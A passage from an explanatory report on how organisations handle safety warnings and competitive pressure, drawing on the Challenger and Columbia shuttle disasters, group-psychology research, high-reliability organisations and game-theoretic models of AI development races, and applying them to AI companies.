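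Computing power could be a stronger control than money because no one can train a frontier model without it. Bernstein and colleagues suggested that companies could tie ethics reviews to the allocation of jobs. An AI company could likewise withhold chips from a training run until reviewers had approved the plan. But the executives who allocate chips also want products to sell. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it anything close to the promised amount.

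An outside supplier could also refuse to serve a dangerous project, though this threat weakens as the developer finds other suppliers. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it exchanged exclusivity for a right to match rival offers. It gave up that right too that October.

Competing funders form a polyarchy, so a developer that one investor turns down can ask another. The largest AI projects are a partial exception. Few investors can supply tens of billions of dollars, and a company may need several of them at once, so an investor who insisted on a safety condition would be hard to replace.

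## Why do teams go ahead despite warnings and repeated reviews?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. NASA controlled the funding, reviewed every flight at four levels of management, and had heard warnings for years about the part that failed.

### The seals on the boosters

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them in segments, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. At each joint, two rubber rings called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping. The second ring was a backup in case the first failed.

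The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the problem with the booster joint back to a test in 1977. Thiokol expected the joint to close as pressure rose inside the booster, but it opened. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and drafted two more memos saying much the same. The Commission found no reply to either. In 1982 Marshall accepted that the second O-ring might not work once the joint had opened, so the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, but managers waived that requirement a few days before the next flight.

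The O-rings that sealed the space shuttle's booster joints were not designed to touch hot gas. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. When more rings burned in 1984, Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that the damage could never exceed 0.090 inches. A laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, which left a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 the damage to a ring in a booster's nozzle reached 0.171 inches. That ring had never sealed, and gas had started to erode the backup ring behind it.

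One of NASA's safety checks probably made the damage more common. Technicians pumped gas into each joint to see whether the rings leaked, and the gas could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings. In the first nine flights, engineers found only one damaged ring in the joints between segments. After NASA raised the test pressure in 1984, more than half the flights had damage in those joints. Engineers knew about the connection, but they kept the higher pressure because it tested the seal better.

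### What the reviews passed on

Before each flight, Thiokol certified in writing that the boosters were ready. Managers then reviewed the flight at Marshall, at the shuttle programme's office in Houston and finally at NASA headquarters. Sah and Stiglitz would call this a hierarchy, and it should let few dangerous flights through because every level can refuse. But the upper levels relied mostly on what the lower ones told them. In February 1985, after the coldest launch so far, an 18-page briefing at Marshall included a warning that low temperatures made leaks more likely, but headquarters got a single page with no mention of temperature.

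That July Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, put a formal constraint on launches because of the seals. He could also waive it, and did for six flights in a row before Challenger's. According to the Rogers Commission, his superiors in Houston and Washington apparently didn't know the constraint existed. In December a Thiokol engineer proposed listing the seal problem as closed, although nobody had fixed it. He later said he did this "because I was asked to". Marshall's tracking system soon listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy called an error. Nobody mentioned the seals in the readiness reviews for Challenger.

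Meanwhile Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his vice-president in writing that a failed joint could kill the crew. Thiokol set up a task force, but it had only eight to ten committed engineers and little help from other departments. One manager, Robert Ebeling, began a report that October with the word "HELP!" He told colleagues that Thiokol should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the seals, but admitted afterwards that he hadn't told the right people.

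### The night before the launch

The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), while the coldest rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). In flight, the joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. In Thiokol's tests, a squeezed ring at 75°F lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds when the gap widened. At 50°F, it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes.

On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers presented their evidence, and Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's recommendation was therefore, in effect, a veto.

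Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again with a sketch and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without polling the engineers and told NASA to launch. When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke.

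Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept objecting after the call. He said he wouldn't want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. But the launch director and the two most senior managers of the shuttle programme never heard about the argument. Mulloy telephoned one of them around 11:30 that night about the ships that would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the seals because he thought people at his level had settled the matter.

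### Having to prove that a launch is unsafe

Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready. That evening, he said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't prove it. Boisjoly noticed the same reversal.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers can show that 60 out of 100 launches are safe and five are unsafe, but can't tell about the other 35. Then 60 launches go ahead if the team has to prove that a launch is safe, and 95 go ahead if objectors have to prove that it is unsafe.

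The evidence on the seals was inconclusive, because most earlier joints had held and nobody could prove that the next one would fail. NASA staff asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. When Thiokol changed its recommendation, its managers called the data inconclusive, although its engineers had wanted to wait precisely because they lacked data below 53°F.

Better evidence was available, but nobody had put it together. The managers looked only at flights with damaged rings, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F without an obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage and found that rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage was about one in 300. This somewhat overstates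 the evidence because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. Still, the full comparison would have given the engineers a much stronger answer when NASA asked for numbers.

### Normalisation of deviance or schedule pressure?

*Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, reports the Commission's conclusion that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. That wording allows two explanations for the launch. Managers may have known of the danger and given in to pressure, or they may have failed to recognise it because they had stopped seeing the damage as a warning.

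Diane Vaughan argued for something close to the second explanation in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. In her account, each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged rings, engineers and managers analysed the damage, found a reason to accept it and treated it as normal on the next flight. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and it didn't require anyone to break a rule or knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared repeatedly accepting the damage to playing Russian roulette.

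Several facts support Vaughan. Thiokol's own analysis in February 1985 described the damage as undesirable but acceptable, and a detailed briefing at headquarters that August concluded it was safe to keep flying. Mulloy had asked for a full history of the damage after the cold launch, which he probably wouldn't have done if he were trying to hide the problem. NASA was also willing to delay, and had called off Challenger's launch the day before because of crosswinds. But NASA had no launch limit for the temperature of the joints, and Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch.

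There is also good evidence of pressure to launch. NASA had planned 24 flights a year by 1990, but the Rogers Commission found that even the nine flights in 1985 had strained the system. The House Committee on Science and Technology accepted that Congress and the administration had helped create the pressure. Mulloy admitted that he may have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch, though he said people had taken the remark out of context. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give Thiokol's contract to a competitor, and the Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation to satisfy a major customer. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him.

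Normalisation explains the earlier years better than pressure does, because NASA and Thiokol began accepting damage when the shuttle was flying only a few times a year. It explains the night before the launch less well, because the engineers objected to launching in temperatures far colder than anything people had come to accept. Pressure from a customer better explains why their managers overruled them.

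### Did NASA's reforms last?

After Challenger, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the joint and created a safety office that reported to the head of the agency. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* also addressed the Commission's complaint about "relentless pressure" to fly more often. The next 87 flights came back safely, but this was limited evidence that the shuttle had become safer. NASA lost two of its first 113 shuttle flights, and if every flight had carried that risk, the chance of 87 in a row without a loss would have been about one in five.

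The second loss was Columbia. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with available pictures, although the design requirements forbade this. Managers had come to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers didn't obtain them. The Board reported that the engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

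It also found schedule pressure. NASA wanted to launch a section of the space station by 19 February 2004, and managers had a screensaver that counted down to that date.

The Board concluded that many of the organisational causes of the Challenger accident remained. This supports Vaughan's theory, but the support is less independent than it seems, because she worked with the Board and helped write its comparison of the two accidents. The evidence about the foam and the missing pictures doesn't depend on her interpretation. The Board also found that safety staff still got much of their funding from the programmes they were checking.

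NASA did better after Columbia. When a large piece of foam came off again in 2005, NASA grounded the shuttle for almost a year. Before the next flight, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching. Their objections reached Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, but he was free to overrule them and did, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The crew returned safely.

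### Do groups take more risks than individuals?

Psychologists have studied whether discussion makes people take more risks. In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, gave management students a series of dilemmas, such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a new company that might fail. Each student chose the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risk. The students then discussed each dilemma in groups until they agreed. The groups accepted worse odds than their members had on average. Other researchers repeated this result, called the risky shift, many times.

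However, some dilemmas consistently made groups more cautious. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that French students' liking for President de Gaulle and dislike of Americans both grew after group discussion. Psychologists came to see the risky shift as one case of group polarisation, in which discussion moves people further in the direction they already lean. A 1986 review by Daniel Isenberg found evidence that this happens both because people hear new arguments mostly for the side they favour and because they adjust their views to look good to the group.

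Group polarisation has replicated well in laboratories, mainly with attitudes and imaginary choices, but results elsewhere are more mixed. In 1973 Clark McCauley and colleagues found that people at a racetrack made safer bets in groups than alone. Discussions with a moderator and balanced information often produce no polarisation. So a committee won't necessarily take more risks than its members would alone, but one whose members already want to launch might. Thiokol's engineers leaned against launching, and the managers left them out of the final decision.

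### Why people keep quiet

Having more people on a project may not make it more likely that somebody will speak up. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Somebody reported it in only 38% of groups of three, compared with the 98% expected if each member had acted independently at the rate of students who were alone. Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it.

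A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues confirmed that each person is less likely to help when others are present, but found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues later studied security footage of 219 public conflicts and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. A visible fight is easier to recognise as an emergency than a worrying test result, and someone who steps in usually isn't contradicting an employer.

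Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees in 2003, and 85% recalled at least one important concern that they hadn't felt able to raise with a boss. They worried most often about how others would see them. The sample was small, and few of the concerns were about catastrophes, so the study is weak evidence of how often people hide a serious danger.

Amy Edmondson uses the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can admit mistakes and ask awkward questions without punishment. In an early study of hospital units, she found to her surprise that better-run teams had more recorded medication errors, apparently because their staff were more willing to report them. If a company sees very few reports of danger, its staff may therefore be afraid to make them. In 2017 Lance Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples and found that psychological safety was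 consistently associated with sharing information and learning. That correlation has replicated well, but most of the studies were surveys, and people may also feel safer because their team is doing well.

The engineer Roger Boisjoly made every argument he had against launching Challenger, but he couldn't make the decision himself, so psychological safety wouldn't have been enough to stop the launch. Some staff at AI companies who have raised warnings have also lacked the authority to decide.

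### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations do dangerous work every day with few disasters. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and called them high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can stop a landing. Karl Weick described a sailor who lost a tool on deck and reported it. Aircraft in the air had to land elsewhere while the crew searched, and the next day the sailor's superiors publicly praised him for reporting the loss.

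Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later listed five habits of such organisations. They study small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the person who knows most about a problem decide what to do. Thiokol's managers went against the last habit when they overruled their own engineers.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that, even with good habits, serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and that leave little time to correct a mistake. Extra safety devices can cause accidents by making a system more complicated.

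Scott Sagan found support for this in the history of American nuclear weapons, though he had expected that history to favour the optimists. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he describes a night during the Cuban missile crisis when a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots started to take off in nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. Sagan thought luck explained part of the good safety record, and that organisations often hid near misses instead of learning from them.

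La Porte replied that his Berkeley group had never claimed to make accidents impossible and had only asked how some organisations did so well. But the group chose organisations with good records and didn't compare them with similar ones that failed, so it couldn't show which habits mattered. American naval aviation also learned from a great many accidents, losing 776 aircraft in 1954 alone.

A good record can also encourage complacency. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that airliners and helicopters near that airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times in a little over three years.

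### Could AI companies learn these habits?

One argument, made in 2023, is that AI companies lack this kind of reliability and would need years to build it. It concerns a plan called carefully bootstrapped alignment. Alignment means making AI systems do what their developers intend. Under this plan, a company uses weaker AI systems to help make stronger ones safe. Before each step up, its leaders ask whether the next system is safe to run, and if they don't know, they stop for as long as necessary.

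Even if the technical part works, the company has to be willing to stop. Careful work is slow and annoying, so employees who don't believe in the danger will look for ways around the rules. During a long pause, managers have to find other work for people who may fear losing their jobs. Researchers who disagree can leave and continue at a competitor. This is the argument for making a reliable culture one of a company's top three priorities, and for keeping the company small until it has one.

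The estimate of how long this takes comes largely from hospitals. Genesis Health System, which runs five hospitals in Iowa, reported that serious safety events fell to zero over eight or nine years of reforms. This evidence is weak, because the hospitals counted their own mistakes and we can't tell from one success how long other organisations would take. But if AI companies need a similar period, even a company that started in 2023 would be less than halfway through.

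Some people who accept the problem think aircraft carriers and hospitals are the wrong models for AI research. Staff in those places repeat similar tasks and usually find out quickly when something goes wrong, while AI researchers keep building new things. Companies that design computer chips or self-driving cars may be a better comparison. They often employ a separate team, sometimes larger than the design team, to look for faults, and a carmaker can start by running its cars on a few streets in good weather. But an error in these industries usually costs money or kills a limited number of people, so the company survives to learn from it.

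Others think companies become careful only when regulators force them to. They can point to banks and medical research, but NASA was a government agency with detailed rules. Rules also work only if people believe in them. For example, one second-hand account describes trained staff in a high-containment laboratory who ignored warnings to replace the filters in their protective suits because nothing bad had happened before.

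The broader dispute is whether safety engineering transfers to AI at all. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) applies ideas from oil refining, where engineers use statistics, investigate near misses and plan maintenance to manage the risk of equipment failure. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that people worried about extinction had made a terrible mistake by rejecting the practices of other engineering fields. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a post from February 2026, disputes that this was a mistake but expresses hope that such methods will eventually apply. One difficulty is that engineers usually start by specifying what a system should do, and nobody has a complete specification for an AI that can invent new technologies and act on its own.

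AI companies write long specifications of how current models should behave. One response to the post was that companies could aim for high reliability in much narrower tasks. A company could also run many AI systems and have them check one another, as engineers build reliable networks from unreliable machines. That works only if the systems fail independently, but copies of the same model will often make the same mistake.

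Sceptics also warn that importing unsuitable procedures could make matters worse. If engineers have to follow checklists that don't fit their work, they will learn to skip steps, and when nothing goes wrong they may start skipping the important ones too.

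## Do money and rivalry make research teams take more risk?

Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers at a time when NASA could have given the company's contract to a competitor. An AI company also has customers to keep and rivals who may build the same thing first. Theorists have worked out how rivalry could lead teams into a disaster that none of them wants. Other researchers have looked for similar pressures in drug companies, laboratories and banks.

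### A race in which precautions cost time

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

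A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's victory. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − e)s. The two choices are equally good when

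s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e.

If the leader's safety level, s, is higher than Δ/e, the second team does better by overtaking. The leader therefore sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1, and the risk of disaster is 1 − s.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety to 0.6 and cuts the risk to 40%. The second team could then win with a safety of 0.3, but it would expect the same payoff from letting the leader win, since half of 0.6 is also 0.3. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

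In this model, waiting for a review committee is a precaution, so only a team with a lead can do it. If the top teams are tied, they take no precautions, however slight their enmity. That result seems too extreme. It arises because the smallest cut in safety is enough to decide a tied race, but real teams can't predict a finish so exactly.

### Why more information can make a race more dangerous

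Armstrong and colleagues also examined what happens when teams know less. Their model has n teams, each with a capability equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. When μ is high, skill counts for more than skipping precautions.

If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose the same safety and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), again up to a maximum of 1.

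Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, a race in which nobody knows any team's capability is never more dangerous than one in which capabilities are public. The leader's safety depends on the gap between the best two teams when capabilities are public, and that gap averages μ/(n + 1), whereas with no information it depends on μ/n, which is larger. Races with a very large lead can't make up for the close ones, because safety cannot exceed 1. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. If skill matters a lot and there are many teams, a weak team is unlikely to win, so adding teams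 can make the race safer.

This might be a reason for AI companies to keep their progress secret, which Armstrong and colleagues mentioned as an option in some races. They also warned that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

Some of the model's other assumptions make a race look more dangerous than it may be. In the model, each unit of precaution reduces speed by one unit, although testing can save time by finding faults early. Teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can't respond when a rival cuts corners or offer to slow down if the rival does too, and no court or customer punishes them for a near miss.

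Other assumptions make the race look safer. Enmity never exceeds 1, so no team would rather have a disaster than lose. Every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, unlike Thiokol's managers. The teams consider only their own payoffs, so a disaster counts as zero whether it bankrupts one company or kills everyone on Earth.

### Would rivals slow down together?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange. In its model, each of two firms keeps advancing until it decides to stop for good. Advancing raises a firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

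If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the extra profit from advancing alone no longer justifies the extra risk. Neither loses much by stopping first, because its rival will see this and stop too. If each firm finds out only after a long enough delay, they may race forever, which makes a disaster certain.

Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is reckless and will never stop. Firms that trust each other very little always race to disaster, while two rational firms that trust each other a great deal almost always stop. At levels of trust in between, either can happen, and faster detection can make matters worse before it makes them better. A firm that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait instead of stopping first.

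In a later model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. Two firms that are level earn more by keeping pace with safety research than by racing forever if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

Here λ is the rate of disaster from racing, g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, and α − β is how fast profits grow when both firms race. If profits grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the firms gain by slowing down together only if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 5% a year. Most people outside the firms would want them to slow down at a much lower risk, but in this model a disaster costs the firms only their future profits.

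Firms that would gain by slowing down may still race. When the risk is moderate, racing and restraint are both stable, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. Racing stops being stable only when the risk is high. Restraint is also harder to maintain if firms can hide a new capability until they deploy it, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

Information is dangerous in the 2013 model but mostly helpful in these models, because firms can do different things with it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice, so a team that finds itself just behind has a reason to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch what a rival does and respond, which makes cheating less profitable. An inspector who confirmed that a company had paused, without revealing how good its models were,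 might provide the benefit without much of the danger.

### When a bigger disaster doesn't deter anyone

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once companies are in a race, the threat of disaster does not ensure that they hold back, however severe it is, if it would hit every competitor equally. This contradicts the common assumption that a bad enough threat would restrain them.

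Suppose two companies are ready to deploy a system that has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, whichever company deploys it. The disaster would cost each company $100 billion. The first to deploy earns $10 billion and the other earns nothing. A company that deploys first expects to lose $10 billion overall, but one that waits while its rival deploys expects to lose $20 billion. Deploying is therefore better by $10 billion, and would be even if the disaster cost ten times as much, because the company faces the same expected loss from disaster either way.

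Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which companies deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. The region grows as the disaster gets worse, because companies then expect a loss from deploying in more situations, while waiting is still no more attractive.

The result depends on the rival going ahead anyway. If waiting would persuade the rival to wait too, each company would be choosing between a $10 billion loss and no loss, and both would wait. Tan cites work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who studied the choice before a race begins and found that cooperation could be stable if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of being first. The possibility of disaster also affects a team's choice in the 2013 model, because a careful rival is less likely to cause one, which gives the team some reason to let it win.

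Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because the winner would still take nearly everything. But a smaller disaster could lead a government to limit what the winner can do with the technology, or to inspect everybody. Either response would change the prize, which Tan treats as fixed.

### Does more money help?

A well-funded company could spend its money on safety, speed or both. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk that AGI turns out disastrous, depending on the size of the market. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

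Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show a clearer effect from dividing the same resources among more firms, which leads the industry to spend more on speed and less on safety. This is an argument for merging AI projects, though it doesn't address the concentration of power that worried Forethought.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI companies. In Gan's scenario, three labs have AI that can automate machine learning engineering, and they race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the labs would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. If they kept racing but each raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance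 would fall only to about 54%.

Gan took the 75% figure from another group's scenario as an illustration rather than estimating it. He also set the labs' sensitivity to competition so that they would race at the speed he had assumed. The exercise therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but it can't show that real companies would race that way.

Two of Gan's conclusions depend less on the exact numbers in the model. The first is that if one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less, so the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that bound everyone. The second is that audits don't reduce the reward for going fast. In the model, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, does not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

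Gan also found that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, since none could get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep much of their research private, and what they do publish also reaches foreign competitors.

### An experiment with imaginary companies

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers copy whichever strategy is doing best. Suppose the race is short, the prize is huge, and skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Developers are collectively worse off if they all skip precautions than if they all take them when the risk of a setback is above 33% (1 − 1/1.5). But they learn to take precautions only when the risk is above 78% (1 − 1/(3 × 1.5)). Between these two levels, they all keep skipping precautions even though they would do better if none of them did.

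Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned an AI race into an online game. Each participant ran an imaginary company against one rival. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

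Whoever got furthest won 100 points, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected participants' choices in a separate gambling task to predict how much risk those participants took in the race, but found no link. Their main regressions covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

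The third group, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The risk level may not explain this result, because the researchers recruited this group after seeing the earlier results. About two-thirds of its members were South African, compared with under a quarter of the group with a maximum risk of 60%. The effect of the risk level was not statistically significant in the regressions, which adjusted for nationality and other differences.

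The payments may help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round game against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also plays safe ties and earns 59 points. One unsafe choice is enough to win outright, and even in the 90% version it carries only a 10% risk of a setback. The expected payment rises to about 99 points. A sensible player might take a small risk in any version of the game.

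Looking for other patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just made one. When another analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless throughout, the link was weaker and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). People may copy a reckless rival, but some of the pattern could come from two reckless people happening to be paired.

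The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but the p-value was 0.048 or 0.113 depending on whether the analysis included first-round choices. Among people who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was reversed, with those further ahead taking more risks. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these patterns, and a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

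### Companies with only one drug

Evidence also comes from drug companies, which have far more money at stake. A new drug normally goes through small Phase I trials, which mainly test safety and dosage, then Phase II trials, which give the first good evidence of whether it works, and finally large Phase III trials. Between phases, the company can drop the drug or pay for the next phase.

In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared established companies with young ones that had never brought a drug to market. The young companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II. Their drugs then had worse results in Phase II and were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval.

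Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers at the young companies didn't want to abandon their only promising product, even when dropping it would have been better for shareholders. An established company can drop a weak drug and move its staff to another one. Young companies might also have started with worse drugs, but that alone wouldn't explain why they advanced more of them.

The pattern was stronger among young companies with a lot of cash, which weakens the hope that a rich company will be careful because it has the money to be. The cash let managers continue without having to persuade new investors that the drug was worth it. The venture capitalists Isin Guler studied similarly struggled to end weak investments.

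An AI company that sells little besides its latest model is in some ways like a drug company with only one drug. A technology company with other large businesses could more easily cancel a model, although its executives might still think they had to keep up in AI. Employees may also have a personal stake in continuing. OpenAI employees' shares were at issue in the 2023 dispute over the company's leadership.

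But Guedj and Scharfstein measured drugs that failed, and a drug that doesn't work is rarely a catastrophe. Regulators also screened these companies' drugs before they reached the public, so a manager who pushed a bad drug forward mostly wasted money, though some patients spent time on a treatment that didn't help them.

### Scientists who hurry

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. The database includes standard measures of each structure's quality, so researchers can compare thousands of projects without relying on anyone's opinion.

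Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these records to test whether competition makes scientists careless. They estimated how important each structure looked before anyone solved it. The more promising structures attracted more competing teams, who solved them faster but less well. Hill and Stein estimated that improving the poor structures had cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the database opened in 1971.

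Important proteins might be harder to study, which could also explain the lower quality of work on them. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists in large publicly funded consortia, whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The link between importance and low quality was much weaker for these scientists, which suggests that rivalry caused at least part of it. They may have differed from other scientists in other ways, but this is better evidence of cause than the drug study provides.

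In another paper, *Scooped!*, the same researchers found that teams that lost a race received about 20% fewer citations than they would otherwise have had. The losing paper still got roughly 45% of the two papers' combined citations. Structural biologists who answered a survey overestimated the harm of losing.

In the race model, teams act on how bad they think losing will be. If a leading team is ahead by 0.3 and its rival's true enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety of 0.6. But if the rival wrongly believes losing would be as bad as a disaster, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3 to stay in front. An AI executive who tells staff that second place is worthless could therefore make a race more dangerous, even if several companies could do well.

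A poor-quality protein structure doesn't kill anyone, and other scientists can redo it. When a mistake could be fatal, researchers might slow down, or they might hurry in the same way and do much more damage. The protein records don't show which they would do.

### Banks with powerful risk officers

Large banks have staff whose job is to stop colleagues from taking too much risk. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored just over 70 large American banking groups on how much power these staff had. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was close to the chief executive's, or if the board's risk committee had experienced members.

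Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on the worst trading days. Between 1995 and 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses the next year. They also earned more on their assets, so caution doesn't appear to have reduced their profits much.

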